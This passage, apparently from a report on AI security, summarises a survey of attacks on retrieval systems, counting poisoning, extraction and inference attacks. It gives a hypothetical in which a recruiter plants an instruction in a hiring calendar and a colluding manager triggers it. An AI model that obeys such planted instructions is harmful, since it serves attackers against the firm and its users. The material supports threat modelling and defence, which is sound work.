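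Nouyep and colleagues reviewed 43 publications on the security of retrieval systems. Of these, 31 focus on attacks and 9 on defences. They catalogue 38 attacks, including 16 that poison the system's data, 11 that extract data and 5 that infer facts about it. Many of the remedies come from the closing sections of attack papers and lack systematic tests against adaptive attackers. These counts are approximate because one person classified the material and the earlier survey used a language model to screen papers.

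The catalogue also treats each attack separately, although attackers can combine them. At the invented firm, a recruiter could hide an instruction in the hiring calendar, and a manager who knew about it could ask the question that triggers it. The firm's scope statement excludes both planted instructions and colluding users, but testing each threat separately could still miss the combination.
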